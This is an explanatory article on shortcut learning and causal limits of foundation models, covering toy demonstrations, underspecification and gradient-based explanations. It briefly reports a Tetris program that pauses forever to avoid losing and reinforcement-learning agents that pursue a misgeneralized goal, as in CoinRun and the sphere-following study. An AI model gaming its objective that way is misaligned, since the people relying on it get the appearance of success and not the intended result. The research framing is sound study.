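# Shortcut learning in foundation models: how correlational data and imperfect training objectives produce brittle models

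## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from an ordinary mistake?

A foundation model is a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, chose the name because such a model is incomplete but serves as the common base for many other systems. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the term "general-purpose AI", also lists image and video generators, robot controllers and models that predict protein structure.

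Developers build these models in stages, starting with pretraining, which takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. The training task comes from the data themselves, so nobody has to label anything by hand. For example, the model may predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence, or the next word from the words so far. Post-training then refines the resulting base model. It often includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset such as a collection of radiology images. It may also include reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good ones. The reward can reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Bommasani and colleagues warned that because so many systems start from the same base model, they all inherit its flaws.

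Each stage has a training objective, a quantity that training pushes down or up. For prediction the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct answer 90% has a loss of 0.11, one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% has a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights θ, to lower the average over all *n* training examples:

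$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is its correct answer. The formula measures only the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, not how the model arrived at it. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to this, because a model can lower its loss by using an incidental feature of the input that correlates with the answer.

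To find out whether a model has learned anything beyond its training examples, researchers test it on new ones. In an in-distribution test, they draw the new examples in the same way as the training data, usually by shuffling one big dataset and setting part of it aside. In an out-of-distribution test, they draw them differently. The same model can get very different results on the two tests. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from wildlife cameras at ten fixed spots in the American Southwest. It got 19.06% wrong on new photographs from the same spots and 41.04% wrong on photographs from nine other spots in the region. The background was an obvious possible cause of the gap, because it hardly changes at a fixed camera. Cropping the pictures to the animals reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the ratio between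 them grew slightly. A gap between the two tests shows that something failed to carry over, but isn't enough to identify what.

### Stars, moons and four kinds of rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the account that later definitions build on. In this account, any trained network implements a decision rule, which maps inputs to outputs. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

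Their deliberately simple demonstration used 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, each containing one white shape. Half showed a star, always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and half showed a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. A plain, fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before) reached 100% accuracy in training with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. On 2,000 test images in which either shape could appear anywhere, accuracy dropped to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve, because the network had learned to classify the shapes by their location instead of their form.

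At least three rules would have served equally well in training: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. This is a case of underspecification, in which several different rules satisfy the training objective equally well. Geirhos and colleagues sort all possible rules into four levels by the tests they pass:

- **Non-solutions** fail on the training data. "Answer *star* if there is a white pixel" is one, because moons have white pixels too.
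- **Overfitting solutions** get the training data right and fail on new examples of the same kind. A table that stored all 4,000 images with their labels would do this.
- **Shortcuts** pass the in-distribution test as well, and fail out of distribution. The location rule belongs here.
- **The intended solution** also works when the shapes move or change size.

An in-distribution test can reveal overfitting but not a shortcut, because the misleading pattern is also present in the test images. This is one way a shortcut differs from an ordinary mistake. If a classifier often mislabels blurred photographs, and a fair share of photographs are blurred, those errors lower its score. A shortcut's errors mostly don't affect the score until the model is tested on images where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

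The two kinds of failure also look different. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference in an agent trained by reward to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, the agent broke down, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept its skills and followed the new bot competently around every obstacle, even though following no longer showed it the right order. It kept following as the penalties mounted, although its input included them.

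Machine-learning researchers describe shortcuts as "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching for small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

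### Cows on grass, with numbers

The field's standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the landscape behind them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a thought experiment, though writers often cite it as an experimental finding. A year earlier, Beery and colleagues had run only a few photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, and for two pictures of cows by the sea its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

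In an invented example, a training set contains 1,000 photographs: 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 450 camels on sand and 50 camels on grass. One possible rule uses only the background, and assigns a 90% probability to "cow" on grass and to "camel" on sand.

| Test photographs | Cows on grass / on sand | Camels on sand / on grass | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training set | 450 / 50 | 450 / 50 | 90% | 0.33 |
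| Backgrounds at random | 250 / 250 | 250 / 250 | 50% | 1.20 |
| Backgrounds reversed | 50 / 450 | 50 / 450 | 10% | 2.08 |

A model that gave each animal a 50% probability would be right half the time, with a loss of 0.69, in every row. The background rule cuts that loss by more than half on familiar data, but does far worse than this baseline when the backgrounds are reversed. Reliance on a reversed cue can push accuracy below chance, which is a useful sign in practice because a failure to learn only pulls accuracy towards chance.

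The rule that scores 90% in the top row still fails completely on some kinds of photograph. The photographs fall into four groups by animal and background. The rule gets every cow on grass and every camel on sand right, and every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore zero. Many studies of shortcuts report this figure next to the average because a high average can include failures like these.

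Unlike the stars and moons example, where shape and location agreed on every training image, this one includes 100 photographs that contradict the background rule. A network that could read the animals' shapes perfectly would therefore achieve a lower loss than one that relied on the background. A common explanation for why networks rely on the background anyway is simplicity bias, a tendency towards rules that are simple for the network to represent or learn. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a large network may memorise the training examples that lack the cue and never learn the relevant features properly. Such a network could score 100% in training and still depend on grass for every new photograph.

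### Faults in the data, the model and the objective

"Spurious correlation", "shortcut" and "objective misspecification" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A spurious correlation exists when a cue and the answer go together in the training data but not in every setting of interest. A model has learned a shortcut when its decisions depend on such a cue. A training objective is misspecified when it rewards something other than what the designers want. Every shortcut therefore involves a spurious correlation, but a model can be trained on data with a spurious correlation without learning a shortcut. Shortcuts and misspecified objectives can each occur without the other.

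The stars and moons example shows that a network can train on data with a spurious correlation without learning a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a second network on the same images with the same loss, and it scored 100% both in training and when the shapes were placed at random. It was a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image. Its last step before classification averaged each filter's responses over all positions. This discarded most of the information about location, so the network could make little use of the correlation.

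CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, is the standard example of a shortcut learned without a misspecified objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, as the designers intended, but they learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, although they missed it less often than an agent entirely blind to coins would have.

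Something similar happens in language-model agents that can call tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent on factual questions, which typically called for a web search, and maths questions, which called for running Python code. The factual questions came with a particular pair of formatting tags. When the same tags were added to a maths question, the agent called the search tool.

An objective can also be bad without producing a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a Tetris program that learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. They count this as shortcut learning, but pausing prevents a loss in every game of Tetris, so the program isn't relying on a cue that could stop predicting losses. Keeping the two problems separate is useful because they need different repairs. A better reward would stop the pausing, but improving the reward for reaching the coin in CoinRun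 would not have helped while the coin stayed at the right-hand end, because going right and going to the coin would still have earned the same reward.

The boundary isn't always sharp. In the cow example, every label is correct and the loss is never lower for a wrong answer. But the loss is averaged over an unbalanced sample, so a designer who wanted equal accuracy on all four groups could fairly say it was the wrong thing to minimise.

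### Intended by whom?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". People sort stars and moons by shape, but nothing in the images makes shape the right criterion. Steinmann and colleagues tried to define shortcuts more precisely. They treat a task as a mapping from input features to a target, and mark a subset of those features as relevant to solving the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any feature outside that subset is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation.

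Steinmann and colleagues' running example is a classifier for waterbirds and landbirds. For the same photographs, the lake behind the bird is a spurious feature if the task is to judge by the bird's body, but if the task is to judge by habitat, the lake is relevant and the body is spurious. They also separate correlations by where they come from. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so that link is "world-induced". If only the waterbird pictures happened to carry a photographer's signature, the link would be "sampling-induced", a product of how somebody collected the data. Better sampling would remove the link between waterbirds and the signature, but not the one between waterbirds and water.

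The formal definition makes the human choice explicit, but someone still has to list the relevant features. It also disagrees with Geirhos and colleagues' test-based definition in some cases. Suppose that a bird classifier relies on the lake in the image, and is never used anywhere that waterbirds appear without lakes or lakes without waterbirds. It takes a shortcut by the relevance definition, but by the test-based definition it does so only if it fails some out-of-distribution test that people care about. The test-based definition is easier to measure, but someone still has to judge which tests matter. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, observe that no rule can hold under every possible change to the data, so a demand for generalisation has no definite meaning until someone specifies which changes count.

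Bell and Wang examined how 287 papers justified calling a correlation spurious. Of these, 44% appealed to generalisation, 36% to relevance, 28% to harm and 18% to what a human would use, with some papers appealing to several. Only 4% used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. That definition fits the purpose badly, because a correlation can be lasting and useful for prediction without being causal. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict tides from moonlight fairly well even though neither causes the other.

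Purely statistical definitions also have problems. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. This definition suits tasks where the core features are noisy. Read strictly, it would exclude the stars and moons example, where the network used location even though shape alone determined the answer and location added no information in training. Jiang and colleagues instead require that the same cue appear with more than one answer, which also excludes the stars and moons. Steinmann and colleagues reply to definitions of this sort that a perfect correlation can be spurious too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no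 unified formal definition.

The most workable definition of a shortcut depends on a stated range of use. A stable feature is one whose relation to the right answer holds across the settings of interest. A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the right answer. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore requires naming the cue and the settings.

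### What selects a shortcut

The definition does not explain why a network learns one rule rather than another. The usual explanation is that the data contain a cue that correlates with the answer, and the training objective rewards using it. The learning method also has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well, and this bias favors the cue over the stable feature. The network therefore learns the shortcut during training, and a later change of setting only exposes it.

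Geirhos and colleagues name four components that jointly determine what a network learns: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. They say that cross-entropy loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In their own experiment, changing the architecture while keeping the images and the loss fixed raised accuracy on scattered shapes from 51.0% to 100%. The experiment didn't test their claim about the loss, and its toy problem with two shapes is very different from pretraining a model on much of the internet.

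The account makes predictions that researchers can test in larger models. Changing only the data, the objective or the learning method should change how much a model relies on the cue. Removing or reversing the cue, while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, should make a model that relies on it perform worse. If a model performs just as badly with the cue intact, something else is causing its errors.

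## Why can't observed data alone show a model which feature matters?

A training set shows which features occurred together, but not what would have happened if someone had changed one feature and left the rest alone. Whether a rule still works in a new setting often depends on the effect of such a change, and a larger dataset of the same kind usually doesn't show it.

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, uses different notation for observing a value and setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y after somebody sets X to x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls these association and intervention, and places them on the first two rungs of a ladder. Counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently, are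 on the third. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, complete knowledge of the associations is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

### One table, several explanations

Imagine an archive of 1,000 hospital scans. Half of them carry a small marker, and half come from patients with a certain disease.

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 400 | 100 |
| Unmarked | 100 | 400 |

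So 80% of the marked scans show disease, compared with 20% of the unmarked ones. What would the disease rate be if staff put the marker on every patient?

Suppose the marker causes the disease, as a metal tag worn on the skin might cause inflammation. Tagging everybody would then give 80% of them the disease. Now suppose instead that the disease leads staff to add the marker, and they mark 80% of sick patients' scans and, out of caution, 20% of healthy patients' scans. Marking everybody's scans would not affect anyone's health, so the disease rate would stay at 50%.

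Both stories produce exactly the same table, because the probability of each combination splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(\text{marker}, \text{disease}) = P(\text{marker})\,P(\text{disease}\mid\text{marker}) = P(\text{disease})\,P(\text{marker}\mid\text{disease})$$

The probability that a scan has both the marker and the disease can be written as P(marker) × P(disease | marker) or as P(disease) × P(marker | disease). Both products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 400 scans in 1,000. Intervening on the marker deletes the factor that describes how the marker normally comes about and leaves the other one alone. If the marker causes the disease, the intervention deletes P(marker), and P(disease | marker) = 0.8 remains. If the disease leads to the marker, it deletes P(marker | disease), and P(disease) = 0.5 remains. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that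 even perfect knowledge of how two variables vary together doesn't reveal which causes which without assumptions about the process behind them.

The same table can arise when neither causes the other. In confounding, a third factor influences both. Suppose that 500 scans come from a clinic for serious cases, where 80% of patients have the disease and the machine stamps a marker on every scan. The other 500 come from a clinic where 20% have the disease and the machine stamps nothing. Adding markers by hand would again leave the overall rate at 50%. (Cues that give away the hospital are a known problem in X-ray models.)

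Selection can create the link too. Suppose the archive began with 1,600 scans, 400 for each combination of marker and disease, so the two were unrelated. A clerk then assumed that marked healthy scans and unmarked diseased ones were mostly filing errors, and threw out 300 of each. The remaining 1,000 scans match the table.

A model that predicts disease from the marker alone gets its lowest possible loss, 0.50, by predicting an 80% chance of disease for marked scans and 20% for unmarked ones. This is true in all four stories because the training examples are the same. The predictions are also right in all four as long as nobody changes how scans get their markers or reach the archive. If staff start marking every scan, the model predicts 80% for everybody. That is correct if the marker causes the disease. In the other stories, only half of the patients are ill, and the loss rises to 0.92,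 which is worse than always predicting 50%.

Data from a changed setting can distinguish between the two explanations, sometimes without labels. Suppose an outbreak raises the disease rate from 50% to 70%. If staff mark the sick, the share of marked scans rises from 50% to 62%. If the marker causes the disease, the share stays at 50%. We can see this difference without diagnosing the new scans, but to interpret it we have to know that the outbreak directly affected the disease and not the markers.

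### When the best predictor relies on the cue

A better network or optimiser won't always avoid a shortcut, because using the shortcut can lower the training loss. Suppose that staff mark the sick, as before, and that the scans also contain a shadow, which appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. The shadow is a stable feature, and staff place their markers without looking at it. A model that uses only the shadow has a loss of 0.50. A model that uses both the shadow and the marker gives a 94% probability of disease when it finds both and 50% when it finds only one, which lowers its loss to 0.37. Training that works perfectly will therefore produce the combined rule. If staff later place markers at random, the loss of the combined rule rises to 0.65, while the loss of the shadow rule stays at 0.50.

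D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier, studied by Winkler and colleagues in 2019, that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that the photographs didn't contain, so the best predictor for those photographs had to use the ink. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis will be given photographs of lesions that nobody has marked yet.

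A rule that ignores the cue can still have the lowest possible loss when the stable feature determines the answer by itself, as shape did for the stars and moons. D'Amour and colleagues argued that many perception tasks are like this, and that failures on them need another explanation.

### Fifty networks that differed only in their seed

They attributed the failures to underspecification, meaning that the training data left the choice between several rules open. They reasoned that if the failures came only from a structural conflict between the training data and the real task, two models trained in the same way should show the same defects. With underspecification, arbitrary details of training might decide which rule each model learns, so their defects could differ.

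D'Amour and colleagues illustrated the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early on, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, and this rate is all that can be estimated from the data. A transmission rate of 0.25 a day with ten-day infections gives a growth rate of 0.15, and so does a rate of 0.65 with two-day infections, so the early curves are the same. But at the epidemic's peak, about 23% of the population is infected in the ten-day case and about 3% in the two-day case. In their simulations, the starting value they gave the fitting program determined the forecast.

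Researchers trained the same neural network many times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies did equally well on an in-distribution test, then ran stress tests, each of which probes a particular behaviour.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, were trained with different random seeds. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7%, so most of the drop was common to all fifty copies rather than due to the seed.

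The medical results were more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the small number of such images (287) didn't explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to vary in how well they handled particular skin types, but chance could explain most of that variation.

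Experiments with BERT, an early foundation model for language, show that models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on shortcuts to different degrees. Researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. For each model, the researchers also measured the correlation between how strongly it linked occupations to gender and the actual share of women in those occupations in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so an arbitrary choice in pretraining can affect everything that developers later build on the model.

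The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If models that rely on different features fit the data equally well, developers can look for one that relies less on the cue without losing accuracy on familiar data. But in the example of the shadow and the marker, giving up the cue raises the loss on familiar data.

### Does passive training rule out causal knowledge?

Foundation models learn most of what they know passively, by predicting data that people collected. Some researchers conclude from this that these models can learn only associations. Chang (2026) formalizes this claim in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, arguing that a language model trained by next-word prediction on observational text cannot reliably compute P(Y | do(X)) for causal structures that the text doesn't explicitly represent.

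The proof resembles the marker example. It compares two worlds that generate the same data, one in which X causes Y and one in which a hidden factor causes both. The loss depends only on the data, so its gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, is the same in both worlds. Chang extends the argument to rewards. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model reached that answer by causal reasoning or through a correlation. In his example, packages fall from red shelves 70% of the time because those shelves stand near a busy loading dock. Packages would fall from a red shelf far from the dock only 10% of the time, but a robot that has learned to avoid red shelves still gets its reward.

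The argument holds for a dataset like the scan archive, but it applies only when the data are observational and don't describe the causal structure. Web text isn't purely observational. It includes reports of drug trials and laboratory experiments, and accounts by programmers who changed one line of code and described what happened. A report that staff once marked every patient for a month, and that the disease rate stayed at 50%, would rule out the explanation that the marker causes the disease. A model could learn this from the report without intervening itself. But the web also contains many confident causal claims with no experiment behind them, so it is a mixed source of causal information.

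Chang also tested language models on 1,360 short scenarios in which a correlation suggests a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly accepted the claim in 17.3% of them, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. These results are weak evidence of what passive training can achieve, because developers had trained the models further after pretraining. The correct answer was also always "no", so a model that generally doubts causal claims would do well. Some of the expected answers were debatable too. All six models in the study got the same six scenarios wrong, and Chang flagged three of those for a review of the answer key.

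*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested more directly what a passive learner can do. Each episode used a small world with five variables, A to E, and a new set of causal links. In the training data, an expert first set each variable in turn to see what else changed. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only to imitate the expert's actions.

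D had no effect on E in any training world, even indirectly, but was the strongest influence on E in the test worlds. The agent detected this new link by running its own experiments and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any one episode, the agent also learned to experiment on just those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

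In another of their experiments, which resembles the stars and moons, an agent had to pick up the one object that differed from the others. In training, that object always differed in colour, shape and texture at once, so the scenes didn't show which feature mattered. Some agents also had to predict a written explanation of each result. When the features no longer went together, agents whose explanations had mentioned shape chose by shape, and those whose explanations had mentioned texture chose by texture.

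Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on next-word prediction. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the feature that mattered was always one of two. The model could apply the strategy to a third feature only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with good prompting, not how it would usually behave.

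Their result also depends on conditions. The training data contained an expert's interventions, and the agent could intervene for itself at test time, which proved necessary. The causal structures were small and had no loops. The result still refutes the claim that passive training can never produce causal knowledge, but it leaves Chang's narrower proposition standing, because a recording of somebody else's experiments isn't observational data.

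### What robustness would require

Richens and Everitt studied what an agent must learn to cope with changes of setting. They proved that if an agent makes the best possible decision after any "local" change to its environment, one can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities of everything that affects its success from its decisions. A change is local if it alters a variable without regard to the values of the others, as when staff mark every scan. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

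The proof relies on the point at which the agent's decision switches, as the scan example can show. Suppose we tell the agent that staff have marked every patient and that doctors then cured a random fraction *q* of them, and we ask whether a given patient is ill. If the marker causes the disease, the probability is 0.8 × (1 − *q*), so the best answer switches from "yes" to "no" at *q* = 0.375. If staff mark the sick, the probability is 0.5 × (1 − *q*), so the best answer is "no" as soon as *q* is above zero. We can therefore calculate P(disease | do(marker)) from the switching point, although nobody asked the agent about causes.

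The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent must cope with local changes to every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- It knows which change has happened. This makes its task easier, so an agent that had to work out the change for itself would need at least as much causal knowledge.
- Its decision doesn't affect the environment. This fits classification but leaves out most games and robotics, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.
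- The best decision differs between some environments, and the probabilities aren't finely tuned to hide a causal link.

Here, "learning a causal model" means that the agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. Its weights need not store anything like a diagram.

An agent that copes with fewer changes may need much less causal knowledge. A classifier that ignored markers would be unaffected by changes in how staff used them, even though it contained no information about why scans had markers. It would not meet the theorem's standard, because it would be less accurate wherever the marker was informative. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), shows that an agent that optimizes only for immediate results can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world. Doing well on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence of causal knowledge, and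 researchers have had to test for it separately, for example in models that predict planetary orbits.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data don't identify the causal structure, an agent cannot learn it, however large the reward. For the scan archive, this agrees with Chang. Without further assumptions, no training method that has only scans and diagnoses can guarantee good decisions under every change.

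### Causal questions with surface clues

Experiments are needed to find out whether language models have learned to reason about causes, but the tests can contain shortcuts of their own. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined CLADDER, a widely used program from 2023 that writes yes-or-no questions about causation. A typical question describes some causal links, gives a few probabilities and asks whether setting one variable would make another more likely. The program can write new questions on demand, so memorising old ones shouldn't help. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning scored 94.7% on 9,866 new questions.

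But the program leaves patterns in its questions. A model can answer many questions about the effect of an intervention by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the wording is "increase" or "decrease". In one category, the correct answer depends only on whether the question is worded positively (something has an effect) or negatively (it does not). Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, certain words and a few of the numbers, and it scored 87%.

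They also deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Removing the causal links and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A good reasoner might guess the missing links, so the small drop isn't conclusive. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the calculation impossible, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Everyday knowledge about a question's subject might explain part of that. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" also reliably turned one of GPT-5.2's correct answers into a wrong one, which is harder to explain.

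Before fine-tuning, four open models that had probably not seen CLADDER scored between 52% and 64%. They all scored above 80% after 2,000 training questions and above 94% after 16,000. The loss covered only the final answer, not how the models reached it. The models improved at about the same rate, although the largest had roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

Some of the gain carried over to CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions, where fine-tuning on 4,000 CLADDER questions raised the four models from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. This improvement need not reflect reasoning, because the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench, so surface features must be informative there too. The leading commercial models scored about 50%, which Clarke and colleagues take as evidence that their success on CLADDER doesn't generalise. That inference is less secure, because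 the prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have held the models back.

Learning surface patterns would therefore explain the fine-tuning gains, though the scores can't rule out some reasoning as well. A better test would use pairs of questions with the same numbers but different causal links. A researcher could describe the scan archive twice, once with a marker that causes the disease and once with staff who add the marker for sick patients, and ask each time whether adding the marker would make disease more likely. The correct answers are "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, but a model that only compares 80% with 20% will answer "yes" both times.

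## Why does training favour a shortcut when a reliable feature is available?

A bird's body is enough to tell a waterbird from a landbird, yet classifiers still rely on the water in the background. They could reach a low loss without this cue, so the explanation must lie in how training reduces the loss.

Researchers study this in models small enough that they can prove what training will do. The outcome depends heavily on the counterexamples, the training examples where the cue points to the wrong answer, such as the cows on sand.

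### Two early explanations

The older explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued that networks generalise well because of this bias. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues described its drawback, proving in an idealised setting that a network first learns a linear function, which only adds up weighted inputs, even when a non-linear one is also available. In the same year Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen found that networks can rely on a feature they can read off linearly instead of a more predictive one that they can't.

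Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a second explanation in 2021, which they named gradient starvation. Suppose there are two possible answers, coded as +1 and −1, and the model outputs a score whose sign is its answer. The margin *m* is the score multiplied by the correct answer, so it is positive when the model is right and grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss on one example is then

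$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The slope of this curve determines how strongly an example changes the weights. Its size is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once a cue has given an example a margin of 5, that example contributes about 75 times less to learning any other feature than it did at a margin of 0.

Both explanations are incomplete. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, object that simplicity bias describes the start of training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the more predictive feature later. Gradient starvation doesn't explain why the network fails to learn that feature from the counterexamples. If the cue gives a counterexample a margin of −5, the slope there is 0.99, so that example keeps changing the weights almost as strongly as it can,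 and the network should eventually learn the stable feature from it.

### Memorising the counterexamples

Puli and colleagues built a task in which this doesn't happen. Each example has an answer *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input *x* made of *d* numbers:

$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta_1, \dots, \delta_{d-2}\,], \qquad P(z = y) = \rho$$

The first number is a cue *z* scaled up by a factor *B*, where *z* equals the answer with probability ρ. The second number is the answer itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. The remaining numbers are noise from a standard normal distribution.

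The experiment used *d* = 300, *B* = 10 and 1,000 training examples. The cue was right 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in testing. The model was plain logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Putting its weight on the second number was enough to solve the task.

After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model was 100% accurate on that data but less than 40% accurate on the test data. Its training loss was around one billionth, so the optimiser hadn't got stuck. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut cue agreed with the answer and about 30% of the time when it didn't. The model had 300 weights for 1,000 training examples, so its shortcut can't be explained by having more parameters than examples, which researchers often blame.

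The explanation has four steps:

1. A rule that gets every training example right can always lower its loss further by scaling up its weights, because every margin grows in proportion. The weights therefore keep growing, and only their relative sizes settle down.
2. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that these relative sizes approach those of the maximum-margin solution. Among all the rules that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.
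3. Relying on the cue keeps that sum small. Because *B* is 10, a weight of 0.1 on the cue produces a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the sum. The stable feature needs a weight of 1, which adds 1.
4. The cue gets the counterexamples wrong, but the model can correct them with the noise, which is different in every example and works like a fingerprint. If the noise weights are a small multiple of the counterexamples' own noise (each multiplied by its answer), the margin of every counterexample rises in proportion to *d*. The other margins move up or down at random by amounts that grow only with √*d*.

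Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 2,000 training examples with 10 counterexamples, 1,000 noise numbers and *B* = 10. A cue weight of 0.3 gives ordinary examples a margin of 3 and counterexamples a margin of −3. Noise weights equal to 0.005 times the summed fingerprints then add about 5 to each counterexample's margin, and typically shift the others by about 0.5 either way. Every training example then has a comfortable margin, and the squared weights add up to 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone. Adding a little of the stable feature would reduce the 0.34 further. But a new counterexample has unfamiliar noise, so its margin stays near −3 and the model gets it wrong.

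The counterexamples keep changing the weights, but the model uses the noise to fit them one at a time instead of learning the feature they share with the other examples. Steinmann and colleagues described the same danger for large networks, and here it appears in one of the simplest models.

Puli and colleagues proved a general version. Let *n* be the number of training examples, *k* the number of counterexamples, $w_z$ the weight on the cue and $w_y$ the weight on the stable feature. For large enough *n*, the maximum-margin solution satisfies $B w_z > w_y$ with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), provided that

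$$k < \frac{n}{10}, \qquad d \ge C_1\, k \log(3n), \qquad B > C_2 \sqrt{d/k}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The model then depends more on the cue than on the stable feature, and it is right on at most half of new counterexamples.

The theorem doesn't formally cover the simulation, because with the constants from the proof, 100 counterexamples among 1,000 would require several billion input numbers, and the simulation used 300. The simulation is separate evidence that the mechanism established by the proof also appears at ordinary sizes.

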